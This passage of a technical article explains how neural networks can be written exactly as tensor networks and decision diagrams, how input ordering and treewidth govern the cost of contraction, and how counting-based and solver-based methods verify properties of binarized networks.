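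More precise weights give the running total more possible values, which makes the cores larger. With 100 binary inputs and whole-number weights from −127 to 127, the total can have up to 12,701 values, and a core can have up to 323 million entries. Each additional bit of precision roughly doubles the number of values and so quadruples the size of the core. If the inputs also have 256 levels, a core can reach about 2.7 × 10¹⁵ entries. We can then split the total into binary digits and add with carries, as in the school example. A total of that size fits into 22 bits, and one addition takes 688 entries, although multiplying the inputs by their weights now needs small circuits too. The cores become tiny, but there are many more of them, with many more connections, so contracting them can take a lot of computation.

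Goessmann and colleagues point out that a neuron's weights can serve as additional inputs if each is limited to finitely many values. For the binarized neuron, this doubles the size of each counting core. The resulting tensor network covers all 2¹⁰⁰ choices of 100 weights at once.

Neurons can also share parts of their counts. If two neurons in a layer have the same weights on some of their inputs, they get the same count over those inputs, so Cheng and colleagues compute it once and pass it to both. When several neurons share a count, the saving is the number of shared inputs times one less than the number of neurons. Finding even the single best group to share is NP-hard, so they use a heuristic. For a network with 2,352 inputs and three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, their solver ran out of memory on a 250 GB machine without sharing, but answered the same queries in under ten minutes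 each with it.

Their encoding is a logic circuit, but the same sharing works in a decomposition hypergraph, where the partial count becomes a node that feeds several edges. However, joining two partial counts takes a larger core than adding one input. For two counts over 50 inputs each, that core has 51·51·101 = 262,701 entries, about 13 times as many as the largest core of the simple chain.

So a single layer has many exact decompositions. They all give the same outputs but have different hidden variables, and a partial count that two neurons share may not mean anything to a person.

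### Neurons as decision diagrams

Ordered binary decision diagrams, which Randal Bryant introduced in 1986, are closely related to the running total. Each diagram tests the input bits one at a time in a fixed order. Each node has one arrow for 0 and one for 1, and every path ends at the output 0 or 1. Two partial inputs lead to the same node if the rest of the computation is the same for both.

Suppose a neuron outputs 1 if at least two of its three inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. If x0 and x1 are both 0, the output is 0 whatever x2 is, and if they are both 1, the output is 1. In the two cases where only one of them is 1, the output equals x2. The four combinations of x0 and x1 therefore lead to three nodes, one for each running total (0, 1 and 2).

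Usturali, Chamon and colleagues (2025), in *A Matrix Product State Representation of Boolean Functions*, turn such a diagram into an exact tensor train. Each level of the diagram becomes a matrix with a single 1 in every row, which marks where the arrow leads. For our neuron, with semicolons between the rows, the product is:

f(x0, x1, x2) = (1−x0, x0) · (1−x1, x1, 0; 0, 1−x1, x1) · (1, 0; 1−x2, x2; 0, 1) · (0; 1)

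For the input (1, 0, 1), the first matrix is (0, 1), for a total of 1. Multiplying by the second gives (0, 1, 0), which is still a total of 1, now out of three possible ones. The third gives (0, 1), and the final vector reads off the output 1. The bond dimension between two matrices is the number of nodes on that level of the diagram. (Diagrams that skip levels need extra nodes first, so that every arrow ends on the next level.)

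Merging can also leave fewer states than a plain count of the inputs that are on. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 if at least 50 of its 100 inputs are on. Once 50 are on, or too few inputs remain to reach 50, the output is settled, so the exact count no longer matters. The widest level then has 51 nodes instead of 101.

*Compiling Neural Networks into Tractable Boolean Circuits* (Choi, Shi and colleagues, 2019) extended this kind of compilation to neural networks. A tractable circuit is one whose form makes certain questions quick to answer. For a neuron with whole-number weights, the compiler only has to track the running total, so each level of the diagram has at most one node for each possible total. The work grows in proportion to the size of the weights, not their number of digits, which is called pseudo-polynomial time. In practice, compilation is fast only when the weights have low precision.

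Tensor trains can be smaller than these diagrams because their entries can be any numbers, not only 0 and 1. Onaka, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Decomposition Meets Knowledge Compilation*, show that tensor trains are the more compact format overall and still support the same efficient operations. In our three-input neuron, for example, the rest of the computation after two inputs is 0, x2 or 1. A diagram needs a node for each of these, but a tensor train needs only a bond dimension of 2, because the constant 0 adds nothing to a sum. Quist, Farreras and colleagues (2026) prove that tensor trains coincide with a more general type of decision diagram that is nondeterministic and has numbers on its edges. They also match tree-shaped tensor networks to a known class of tractable circuits.

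The larger form may be better for interpretation. Gauge freedom lets us scramble the cores of an ordinary tensor train without changing the tensor. But Usturali and colleagues show that if every row must contain a single 1, the fully compressed chain is unique for a given order of the inputs, apart from the numbering of the states. Each state then stands for a specific set of partial inputs, such as those with exactly one input on so far.

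### The order of the inputs

When all the weights of a neuron are equal, it doesn't matter in which order the inputs join the total. For many other functions it matters a great deal. A standard example is testing whether two strings of ten bits, x0 to x9 and y0 to y9, are equal. Consider the array over these 20 bits that has a 1 wherever the strings are equal and a 0 elsewhere, and write it as a tensor train in two different orders:

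| Order of the bits | Largest bond dimension | Entries in the largest core |
|---|---|---|
| x0, y0, x1, y1, …, x9, y9 | 2 | 4 |
| x0, x1, …, x9, y0, y1, …, y9 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

*CFLOBDDs* (2022) writes the equality test as a product with one factor per pair of bits, which explains the first row. In the interleaved order, the chain has to carry the value of x0 only as far as y0, which takes two states. If the two bits differ, their factor is 0 and makes the whole product 0, so the chain doesn't have to carry any other information to the next pair. (A decision diagram needs three nodes at the same point because mismatches need their own node.) The same core repeats for every pair. *CFLOBDDs* introduces a type of diagram that stores such repeated parts only once, so its size grows with the logarithm of the number of bits, while an ordinary diagram grows at least linearly.

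In the block order, all ten bits of x come before the first bit of y, so the chain has to carry the whole string x, which has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible values, across the middle. Each of the two cores next to the middle has as many entries as the complete array, so splitting the array saves no space. According to *Exponential Separation between Quantum and Classical Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* (2022), decision diagrams that use this order have a width of at least 2ⁿ for strings of n bits.

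Choosing different numbers for the cores cannot reduce the bond dimension either. If we cut the chain in the middle and arrange the array as a matrix with a row for each x and a column for each y, we get the 1,024 × 1,024 identity matrix. Its rows are linearly independent, so its rank is 1,024. *Factor Rank* (2026) proves that in chains and all other tree-shaped networks, the bond dimension at a cut is never smaller than the rank of the corresponding matrix, and that the best network for a given tree attains this rank at every cut. The minimum bond dimension at the middle cut is therefore 1,024.

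A single neuron can have the same problem. For example, suppose a neuron takes the 20 bits as inputs, with weights 512, 256, …, 2, 1 for the x bits and −512, −256, …, −2, −1 for the y bits, and outputs 1 if the weighted sum is at least 0. This neuron tests whether the binary number x is at least as large as y. If we interleave the bits, starting with the largest weights, the chain needs only three states after each pair: x is larger, y is larger, or they are equal so far. It needs four states between the two bits of a pair. In the block order, the chain must again carry all 1,024 values of x. *OBDD-Based Representation of Interval Graphs* (2013) lists the equality and greater-than tests among the functions that need an interleaved order for a compact diagram.

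*Fast OBDD Reordering using Neural Message Passing on Hypergraph* (2018) gives an example from Bryant's work that looks even more like a neural network. The function is x0x1 ∨ x2x3 ∨ …, an OR of ANDs, which a layer of AND neurons feeding one OR neuron could compute. With the n inputs in their natural order, the diagram has n + 2 nodes. If all the even-numbered inputs come first, it has 2^(n/2+1) nodes. For 20 inputs, the count rises from 22 to 2,048, and for 100 inputs, from 102 to about 2.3 × 10¹⁵.

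A decomposition hypergraph avoids this problem when we store the tensor, because it doesn't arrange the variables in a line. We can test the two strings for equality with ten cores that each compare one pair of bits and nine AND cores that combine the results. These cores have 152 entries in total, whatever order we list the bits in. Order matters again when we contract the cores, because we have to contract them in some sequence.

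For equality or addition, a person can see which bits belong together. This is seldom as clear from the weights of a trained neuron, and finding the best order is NP-complete for decision diagrams. Usturali and colleagues apply this result to their matrix chains, and add that nobody yet knows which features of a function keep the bond dimension small. In practice, people use heuristics. *Fast OBDD Reordering using Neural Message Passing on Hypergraph* says that genetic algorithms and simulated annealing often find the best orders, but both are slow.

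## Which questions about the decomposed network can be answered cheaply?

Splitting a network's tensor into small cores lets it be stored in less memory, but some questions about the network still take a lot of computation to answer. Running the network on one input takes a single pass through the cores, however they are connected. Counting the inputs that lead to a certain output requires summing over all inputs at once, which can produce intermediate arrays far larger than any core, depending on how the cores are connected.

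Goessmann and colleagues describe three ways to avoid contracting the whole network at once. All three pass small arrays, called messages, between neighbouring cores (those that share a variable). To compute the message from one core to a neighbour, we contract the core with the messages from its other neighbours, keeping open only the variables that the two cores share.

### Running the network on one input

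Directed belief propagation follows the arrows of the decomposition hypergraph:

1. Attach to each input node the one-hot vector of its value.
2. Pick a core whose incoming nodes all have a one-hot vector.
3. Contract the core with these vectors. They select one column, which holds the one-hot vectors of the outgoing nodes.
4. Pass these vectors on to every core that uses those nodes, and repeat until the outputs have their vectors too.

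In the three-neuron XOR network, h1 is the OR of the two inputs, h2 is their AND, and y is 1 if h1 is 1 and h2 is 0. For the input (1, 0), the first two cores give (0, 1) for h1 and (1, 0) for h2. These two vectors select the column (0, 1) of the third core, so y is 1.

Goessmann and colleagues state in Theorem 5 that every message is the one-hot vector of the value that the network computes at that point, so the scheme reproduces the forward pass, the ordinary way of running a network. It is exact for any wiring without directed cycles, including skip connections and neurons that feed hundreds of others. Separate messages about two variables lose any information about how the two depend on each other, but no such information exists when both values are certain.

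We use each core once and look up only one of its columns, so the parity network with 57 neurons takes 57 look-ups. The original program can answer this question too, so answering it would not justify the tensor form on its own.

### Counting over all inputs

To sum over a binary input instead of fixing it, we attach the vector (1, 1) to its node. Consider a neuron that outputs 1 if at least 50 of its 100 binary inputs are on. Its cores form a chain that adds one input at a time to a running total, so we can count the inputs that turn it on with a hundred small contractions instead of checking all 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) cases. The message passed along the chain lists the number of ways to reach each total. It is (1, 1) after the first input, (1, 2, 1) after the second and (1, 3, 3, 1) after the third, which are rows of Pascal's triangle. The last message has 101 entries, and those for totals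 of 50 or more add up to about 6.8 × 10²⁹, or 54% of all possible inputs.

Tree belief propagation extends this from chains to trees. Draw a dot for each core and a line between any two cores that share a variable. If the drawing is connected and has no loops, Goessmann and colleagues call the hypergraph a tree. The procedure is:

1. Start at the leaves, the cores with only one neighbour, and compute their messages.
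2. Once a core has messages from all its neighbours but one, compute its message to the remaining neighbour.
3. Continue until a message has gone in both directions along every line.
4. Contract each core with all its incoming messages.

By Theorem 3, the last step gives the exact marginal of each core's variables, which is the contraction of the whole network with only those variables open. The proof uses the fact that removing any line splits a tree into two parts. The message along that line equals the contraction of the entire part behind it, so it can replace that part when the rest of the network is contracted. A tree with n cores takes 2(n − 1) messages.

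School addition is a good example, because only the carries connect its cores. Suppose we add two random three-digit numbers in which every digit from 0 to 9 is equally likely, leading zeros included. We attach a vector of ten entries of 0.1 to each input digit:

- The units core gives (0.55, 0.45) for the first carry, since 45 of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 10 or more.
- The tens core gives (0.505, 0.495) for the second carry.
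- The hundreds core gives a probability of 0.4995 that the sum is at least 1,000.

This is exactly right, because 499,500 of the million pairs have such a sum. If we also fix the leading digit of the sum to 1, the hundreds core gives the probabilities of the input digits in those cases. The first number then starts with 9 in about 19% of these cases, compared with 10% of all pairs. For ten-digit numbers there are 10²⁰ pairs, but we need only seven more carry messages.

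A single variable shared by three cores creates a loop in the drawing, because each core is a neighbour of the other two. We can remove this loop with a copy tensor, which has a 1 where all its indices are equal and a 0 everywhere else. We give each core its own copy of the variable and connect the copies through the copy tensor, which turns the triangle into a star.

### What goes wrong in a loop

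Copy tensors do not remove every loop. In the XOR network, h1 and h2 take the same inputs and feed the same output neuron, so two paths connect each input to y. If both inputs are fair coin tosses, h1 is 1 with probability 3/4 and h2 with probability 1/4. If we pass these two messages to the output core separately, it combines them as if they were independent and gives y = 1 a probability of 3/4 · 3/4 = 9/16. The correct probability is 1/2, because XOR is 1 for two of the four inputs. The error arises because h2 can be 1 only when h1 is also 1.

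We can fix this by merging h1 and h2 into one variable with four states. The state (0, 0) has probability 1/4, (1, 0) has 1/2, (0, 1) has 0 and (1, 1) has 1/4. The output is 1 only in the state (1, 0), so it is 1 with probability 1/2. Merging enough variables turns any network into a tree, but each merger multiplies the number of states.

If we only want to know which states are possible, we can leave the loops in place. Constraint propagation uses messages of zeros and ones, with a 1 for every state that we have not yet ruled out:

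1. Start with all messages full of ones.
2. Recompute a message by contracting its core with the messages from the other neighbours, then replace every nonzero entry with 1.
3. If the message has changed, recompute the messages that depend on it.
4. Stop when no message changes any more.

The procedure always stops because an entry can change from 1 to 0 but never back. A message with 101 entries can therefore change at most 101 times, so the work stays moderate as long as the cores are small.

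According to Theorem 9, constraint propagation is sound, meaning it never rules out a state that can occur. The proof uses two facts about logic. A conclusion that follows from some of the constraints still follows when we add the others, and adding such a conclusion to the constraints does not change their solutions.

Goessmann and colleagues use the method to solve a 4 × 4 Sudoku with seven given numbers. They represent the puzzle with 64 yes/no variables, one for each combination of cell and number, and 64 rules, each requiring exactly one of four variables to be true. The first row already contains a 3, so the 3 in the top left square must go in the second row. One of the square's two cells in that row contains a 2, so the 3 goes in the other. Steps like this fill the whole grid, even though the 64 variables have 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible combinations of values.

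However, the method can miss conclusions that depend on many constraints at once. For example, if we compute the XOR of each pair among three bits, the three results cannot all be 1, because at least two of the bits are equal. But if we set all three results to 1 and propagate, every message stays at (1, 1), because each XOR on its own allows both values of each of its bits. Full contraction gives 0, which proves that there is no solution. For a neural network, if propagation gives 0 for an output value, then no input produces that value, which is useful for verification. If it gives 1, there may or may not be such an input.

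### Why dense layers are expensive

In a dense layer, every neuron takes every input. Suppose two neurons have the same 100 binary inputs, and each has its own weights of +1 or −1. Each neuron alone is a chain with a running total, and we can count over its inputs as above. Because the two chains share their inputs, the combined network has many loops. Switching on one input changes both totals, so to sum over that input we have to track both totals in a joint table.

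Each total has 101 possible values, so the joint table has 101² = 10,201 entries. (At most 2,601 of the combinations can actually occur. This happens when the two neurons have equal weights on half of the inputs and opposite weights on the other half.) Every further neuron multiplies the size of the table by 101, but it adds only 687,002 entries to the stored cores:

| Neurons | Entries in all cores | Entries in the joint table |
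|---|---|---|
| 1 | 687,002 | 101 |
| 2 | 1,374,004 | 10,201 |
| 10 | 6,870,020 | 1.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 16 | 10,992,032 | 1.2 × 10³² |

With ten neurons, we can skip part of the table. Each total changes by 1 for every input that is on, so the totals are either all odd or all even. That still leaves up to about 2 × 10¹⁷ combinations. With 16 neurons, the full table is larger than the list of all 2¹⁰⁰ input settings, so we might as well run the network on each setting. The forward pass doesn't have this problem. Fixing the inputs gives each total a single value, so ten neurons need only ten numbers.

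### Treewidth

Treewidth measures how much merging a given wiring needs. It is defined on a graph whose dots now stand for variables, with a line between any two variables that occur in the same core. A tree decomposition groups the variables into overlapping bags and arranges the bags in a tree. The variables of each core must appear together in at least one bag, and the bags that contain a given variable must form a connected part of the tree. The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any decomposition.

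The bags correspond to the merged variables. If each variable has d states and the treewidth is w, the largest table has about d^(w+1) entries. For m neurons with shared inputs, we can use bags that hold the m running totals, the next input and one updated total, which gives a width of m + 1. Treewidth depends on the number of variables, not on how many states each has, so here each additional unit of width multiplies the table's size by 101 instead of 2.

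Most known bounds concern logical formulas. Model counting (#SAT) means counting the assignments of truth values that make a formula true. These assignments are called models, but they are unrelated to machine learning models. The formula is usually an AND of clauses, each an OR of variables or their negations. Fully contracting a tensor network with one core per clause and one copy tensor per variable gives the number of models.

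*Tensor Network Contractions for #SAT* (Biamonte, Morton and Turner, 2014) bounds the contraction time in terms of c, the number of variables that occur in more than one clause. Fixing such a variable to 0 or 1 removes its copy tensor and cuts all the connections through it. Fixing all c variables leaves a tree, which is quick to contract, and there are 2^c ways to fix them. The total time is therefore 2^c times a polynomial, which is manageable if c grows no faster than the logarithm of the formula's size.

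Other algorithms use the treewidth k of the formula. Biamonte and colleagues cite one that counts the solutions of a formula with n variables in time 4^k · (n + n² log₂ n). The treewidth is never larger than c and can be much smaller, but computing it is NP-hard, whereas c can be read directly off the formula.

These bounds need care when a single tensor has so many indices that it is too large to store. *Efficient Contraction of Large Tensor Networks for Weighted Model Counting* (Dudek, Dueñas-Osorio and Vardi, 2019) shows how to split such tensors into small ones along a tree decomposition. If the graph with the original tensors as vertices has treewidth w, the paper proves that no intermediate tensor needs more than 4(w + 1)/3 indices, rounded up. Earlier constructions gave a bound of 3(w + 2). For w = 20, this lowers the bound from 66 binary indices to 28, or from 7 × 10¹⁹ entries to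 268 million.

A dense layer has a large treewidth in that drawing too. Every input has a line to every neuron, and Biamonte and colleagues note that the treewidth of such a graph is the number of inputs or the number of neurons, whichever is smaller. For a layer with 784 inputs and 100 neurons, it is 100. The bound of Dudek and colleagues also requires tensors that can be split without introducing larger indices. An OR clause can be split this way because we only have to remember whether any of its variables has been true so far, but a neuron that counts to 50 needs a larger index because we have to remember the count.

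Planar networks, which can be drawn without crossing lines, are easier. Kourtis, Chamon and colleagues prove in *Fast counting with tensor networks* (2019) that the exponent for N tensors grows only with the square root of N in such networks, provided that the number of indices per tensor and the number of states per index stay bounded. Dense layers don't meet the planarity condition either, because even three inputs that each connect to the same three neurons can't be drawn without a crossing.

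### How hard contraction is in general

Contracting an arbitrary tensor network is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem in the class #P. These are problems of counting solutions that can each be checked quickly. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, and sometimes much harder. For example, finding a solution to a logical formula with two variables per clause is easy, but counting all its solutions is as hard as any problem in #P.

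The same hardness applies to neural networks. A neuron can represent a clause by outputting 1 exactly when at least one of the clause's conditions holds, and a final neuron can represent the whole formula by outputting 1 exactly when all the clause neurons do. Counting the inputs for which this network outputs 1 is the same as counting the solutions of the formula, so no way of writing networks as tensors can make such questions answerable with little computation in every case. Goessmann and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their conclusion and name error bounds for approximate methods as future work.

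Even choosing the order in which to merge the cores is difficult. The order does not change the result, but it can enormously change the size of the intermediate tensors. Kourtis and colleagues point out that finding the best order is NP-hard for general networks, so people rely on heuristics for networks that are not planar. For planar networks, Dudek and colleagues refer to an algorithm that minimises the number of indices of the largest intermediate tensor in time cubic in the number of shared indices.

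In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic presented algorithms that solve #P-complete problems in subexponential time, which Kourtis and colleagues had considered unlikely to be possible in 2019. For a formula with n variables, three variables per clause, and a number of clauses proportional to n, the algorithms can find a solution or count all solutions in time 2^O(n/√log n). Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026) explain in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* that these algorithms refute the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard such problems are.

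This carries over to basis encodings. Meichanetzidis, Laakkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage*, show how to turn a tensor network of zeros and ones into a formula whose number of solutions equals the value of the contraction. If the cores have bounded size, the number of variables in the formula is proportional to the number of cores. OpenAI also proved a stronger theorem that, according to Strassle and Subercaseaux, applies directly to the contraction of Boolean tensor networks.

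For networks of any realistic size, this makes no difference yet. Meichanetzidis and colleagues cite an estimate that, on hard random formulas, the new algorithms overtake brute force only when n exceeds 2 to the power of 550 billion. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) reproduces another estimate, which puts the crossover for Anthropic's algorithm at 2²⁷⁵⁶¹⁶ clauses, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

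The new algorithms split a network into a sum of many simpler networks, some with negative signs. This technique may turn out to be more useful than the algorithms themselves. *Lowered crossover points* applies it to four tensors in which each pair shares an index with N values. Ordinary contraction, which merges two tensors at a time, takes at least about N⁴ steps in any order, while the new technique takes about N^3.93. Meichanetzidis and colleagues suggest combining the technique with the best existing contraction software, which might make it practical.

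### Contraction against dedicated counting programs

Tensor contraction has outperformed dedicated model counters on some structured problems. Kourtis and colleagues tested two kinds of problem on random graphs in which every vertex has three neighbours, with 1,000 random instances per size. They compared their programs with miniC2D, the dedicated counter that scaled best in their tests.

In the first problem, every clause has three variables and is true if exactly one of them is true. Every variable occurs in two clauses. All the tensor methods were faster than miniC2D, even a greedy one that always chooses the merger with the smallest result. The better methods, which look for parts of the graph joined by few connections, reached 300 variables with a median time of around 100 seconds, though exceptional instances took around 10,000. Kourtis and colleagues knew of no other counter that came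 close to this size.

The second problem is to count vertex covers, sets of vertices that include at least one end of every line in the graph. On the largest graphs that both programs could handle, contraction guided by graph partitioning was more than ten times as fast as miniC2D. For graphs with 152 vertices, miniC2D won on only one of 1,000 instances. (Both programs used floating-point numbers, so their counts were only approximate beyond about 100 vertices. Exact counts need more digits, which makes each step slower but does not change how the cost grows.)

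Dudek and colleagues repeated the vertex cover test with contraction orders from tree decompositions, using 100 graphs of each size and a limit of 1,000 seconds. Tensor methods were fastest from 110 vertices upwards. At 220 vertices, only their best method solved at least half of the graphs.

Their second test used 1,091 formulas that encode calculations in Bayesian networks, which model how uncertain quantities depend on each other. Many of these formulas have a variable that occurs in a great many clauses. The tensor methods that don't split large tensors solved only one formula within the time limit. With splitting, contraction was the fastest approach on 231 formulas, including 62 on which three established counters all ran out of time. But each of those counters solved more formulas overall than any single tensor method. Dudek and colleagues therefore recommend contraction as one tool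 among several.

In this respect, neural networks resemble the second test more than the first. In the random graphs, each vertex has three neighbours, while an input to a dense layer may have a thousand. Kourtis and colleagues expect their methods to work best on sparse graphs and to do worse as the number of clauses per variable grows. They also stress that the amount of computation depends only on the graph and not on the numbers in the tensors. Linear algebra makes it easy to count the solutions of a system of XOR equations, but their contraction methods take as long on this problem as on a hard one with the same graph. Such methods would also be no faster on a network whose trained weights follow a simple pattern.

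Newer software has mainly made contraction easier to use. *Programming guide for solving constraint satisfaction problems with tensor networks* (2025) presents Julia packages that translate a problem into a tensor network, search for a good contraction order and analyse the set of solutions. The guide recommends this approach for counting solutions. For finding a single solution, it usually recommends other methods, especially when the graph is highly connected, and notes that algorithms that branch on one variable at a time often work better. Searching for one input that makes a neural network fail is a single-solution problem.

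Researchers have also counted over a neural network's inputs without contracting tensors. *Fast quadrature of neural networks via #SAT* (2026) sums a network's rounded outputs over a grid of inputs by translating the sum into a single model count, without visiting each grid point. The experiments use the dedicated model counter GANAK instead of the new subexponential algorithms. The networks have eight or twelve inputs and at most 17 hidden neurons, so exact counting on neural networks is still at a very small scale.

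The table lists the main options for a network that is already split into small cores:

| Question | Method | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the output for one input? | Directed belief propagation | Exact for any wiring without directed cycles | One look-up per core |
| How many inputs give a certain output, or what is the average output, if the cores form a tree? | Tree belief propagation | Exact | Two messages per pair of neighbouring cores |
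| The same, if there are loops | Full contraction with merged variables | Exact | Exponential in the treewidth with current software; #P-hard in general |
| The same, if fixing a few shared variables leaves a tree | One tree contraction for each way of fixing them | Exact | 2^c tree contractions for c binary variables |
| Which states can never occur? | Constraint propagation | Never rules out a possible state, but may miss impossible ones | Polynomial in the size of the cores |

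## Can the tensor form prove that a network has a property?

Verifying a neural network means proving that it has a property for every input in a set, instead of checking a sample. With a basis encoding, we can do this by counting the inputs on which the network violates the property.

### Counting violations

We start by listing the pairs of input and output that the property forbids. Let F(y, x) be the tensor with a 1 for every forbidden pair and a 0 for every other pair. We contract F with the network's basis encoding β and leave no variable open:

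violations = Σ over x and y of β(y, x) · F(y, x)

Each input x adds 1 to the sum if the network's output for x is forbidden and 0 otherwise, so a sum of zero proves that the network has the property.

Take the three-neuron XOR network, in which h1 is on if at least one input is on, h2 is on if at least two are, and y is 1 if h1 is on and h2 is off. The property is "y = 1 only if exactly one input is on". It forbids nothing when y is 0, so we need only the entries for y = 1:

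| (x0, x1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F for y = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| β for y = 1, original network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| β for y = 1, threshold of h2 raised to 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying the first two rows entry by entry and adding the products gives 0, which proves the property. If we raise the threshold of h2 from 2 to 3, h2 never switches on, because two inputs can't add up to 3. The network then computes OR, and the sum is 1. Leaving the inputs open in this contraction gives (0, 0, 0, 1), so the violating input is (1, 1).

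For a larger network, F is as unmanageable as β, but we can often split it too. Suppose a network labels an image of 100 black or white pixels as a 3, and we want to prove that this label is robust, meaning that changing up to five pixels never changes it. A chain of cores can count the changed pixels. It needs six states, for 0 to 5 changes, since images with more changes contribute nothing. A vector at the output marks every label except 3. We attach these cores to those of the network and contract everything. The amount of computation depends mostly on the network, since counting the changed pixels makes the joint table of running totals at most six times larger.

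### Verification as entailment

In logic, a knowledge base is a set of formulas that we accept as true. It entails another formula f if f is true whenever the whole knowledge base is. Goessmann and colleagues define entailment by a contraction. The knowledge base KB becomes a tensor with a 1 for every assignment of values that makes all its formulas true, and ¬f = 1 − f has a 1 wherever f is false. KB entails f if

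⟨KB, ¬f⟩ = 0

with no open variables. If KB is the encoding of a network and f is the property, then ¬f is our tensor F. Proving that the network has the property is therefore the same as proving that a complete description of the network entails it. If we use f instead of ¬f and get zero, the knowledge base contradicts f, which here means that the network violates the property on every input.

A contradictory knowledge base entails everything, because no assignment makes it true and every contraction with it gives zero. The encoding of a network can't be contradictory, since every input has an output. But if we restrict the property to certain inputs and mistakenly write a restriction that no input meets, every network will pass. It's worth checking for this first by contracting the restriction alone, which gives the number of inputs it covers.

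### What a count adds to a yes or no

Many verifiers only determine whether a violation exists. In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) ask how many there are. Dividing the number of violations by the number of inputs that the property covers gives the exact share on which the network fails. In our example, 79,375,496 images differ from the original in at most five pixels. The network fails on 1% of them if 793,755 get a different label and on about one in ten million if eight do, but a yes-or-no verifier gives the same answer in both cases.

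Baluta and colleagues argue that the share is often what we want to know. Developers usually claim that a system works with high probability, not that it always works, and the way networks are trained makes some violations likely. Their benchmark supports this argument, since 835 (87%) of the 960 robustness queries that Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) used from it have a violating input.

Using these counts, Baluta and colleagues also found that two training methods meant to make networks more robust produced networks that were less robust than an ordinary one. They then planted backdoors in digit classifiers and measured what share of all possible images with the trigger got the attacker's label. This share could differ significantly from the attack's success rate on test images.

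Random sampling also estimates the share of inputs that violate a property, with much less computation, but it misses rare failures. If one input in a billion violates the property, a sample of a thousand has only a one in a million chance of including one.

The share depends on how we weight the inputs. Baluta and colleagues weight them all equally and leave other weightings to future work. But nearly all of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible images of 100 black or white pixels look like random noise, so a failure rate over all of them is little evidence of how the network does on digits. It helps to count only images close to a real one. In the tensor form, we could also replace the vector (1, 1) at each input with the probabilities of that pixel being white or black. This treats the pixels as independent, though, which they aren't in real images. A realistic weighting would need a second tensor network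 for the distribution of images, which would make the contraction harder.

### Tools that search for a violation

The established tools for deciding whether a network has a property search for a single input that violates it, rather than summing over all inputs. If they prove that no such input exists, the property holds.

A SAT solver does this for logical formulas. It gives a variable a value, works out what follows, and repeats this until it finds a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, it identifies the choices that caused it, adds a clause that excludes that combination, and backtracks. For verification, the formula combines the network with the negation of the property. Entailment in the sense of Goessmann and colleagues holds exactly when this formula has no solution, so a SAT solver and a contraction can answer the same question.

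Earlier work translated every neuron of a binarized network into many small clauses. The solver in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) handles neurons directly. For the earlier example of a neuron that outputs 1 if at least 50 of its 100 inputs are on, the solver sets the output as soon as the known inputs determine it. It can also infer inputs from the output. If the output must be 1 and 50 inputs are already off, the other 50 must be on.

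This is the same running total as in the tensor chain. Contraction keeps a table of all the totals that could occur, which grows exponentially when several neurons share inputs. The solver keeps only the current counts for each neuron, so it needs much less memory, but it may have to try a great many combinations of choices, which can take a very long time.

Jia and Rinard tested convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters across an image) on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Checking one image took between 0.015 and 0.18 seconds on average, which was 338 to 2,441 times as fast as earlier exact verification of ordinary networks with the same architectures. The binarized networks were usually less accurate. In the CIFAR10 test that allowed each colour value to change by up to 2/255, the smaller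 binarized network classified 46.6% of the unchanged images correctly and was provably robust on 26.1%, compared with 61.1% and 45.9% for its ordinary counterpart.

Much of the speed came from training the networks to be easy to verify. Jia and Rinard made many weights zero and penalised high bounds on the number of inputs a neuron has to count. In their larger MNIST network, the penalty reduced the average bound from 148 to 2.7. The average solving time on 40 images fell from about 2,443 seconds to 0.005, while accuracy on unchanged images fell from 98.9% to 96.3%.

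The same training should make contraction easier. A chain can stop counting once the total exceeds the bound, so a neuron with a bound of 148 needs 150 states and one with a bound of 3 needs only five. For ten neurons with the same inputs, lowering the bound from 148 to 3 shrinks the joint table from about 5.8 × 10²¹ entries to under ten million. For a hundred neurons with a bound of 3, the table would still have about 10⁷⁰ entries, so contraction would also rely on the zero weights to break up the connections between inputs and neurons.

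SMT solvers combine this kind of search with arithmetic, so they suit networks that are only partly binarized. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) adds support for binarized layers to the SMT-based verifier Marabou. The experiments use the verifier to check the robustness of a digit classifier with 784 inputs and six binarized blocks on 500 images that it classifies correctly.

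Integer programming instead describes each neuron by linear inequalities over variables that can only be 0 or 1, and leaves the search to general optimisation software. *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks* (Lazarus and Kochenderfer, 2022) reports that verification took about 0.2 seconds per image on average for a classifier of digit images with black and white pixels.

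*On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025) studied nine digit classifiers with 200 to 1,100 hidden neurons in two to four layers. It limited the total change to an image's pixels, counting a pixel turned from black to white as 1. With an hour per query, its best method could guarantee that the label would stay the same up to an average total change of 7.2 for the smallest network and 3.9 for the largest. An older formulation that treats each wrong label separately reached only 0.6 on the largest.

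Most of the improvement came from a layer-by-layer pass before the main search, in which Kim and Luedtke find which neurons have the same output for every permitted input and which pairs of outputs can't occur together. They add these facts as constraints. Constraint propagation on a tensor network can also find neurons with a fixed output, but its messages each describe a single variable, so they can't represent a fact about a pair. The facts about pairs made a large difference on the deeper networks.

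### Proofs that another program can check

If a solver reports that no violation exists, we have to trust that its code is correct. Yang and colleagues point out that tools in the annual competition for neural network verification have repeatedly given wrong answers. Their SAT solver, which also handles neurons directly, therefore writes a proof, and a separate program checks every step. They formally verified this checker down to its machine code. During development, failed checks exposed a subtle bug that had led the solver to wrong conclusions about neurons.

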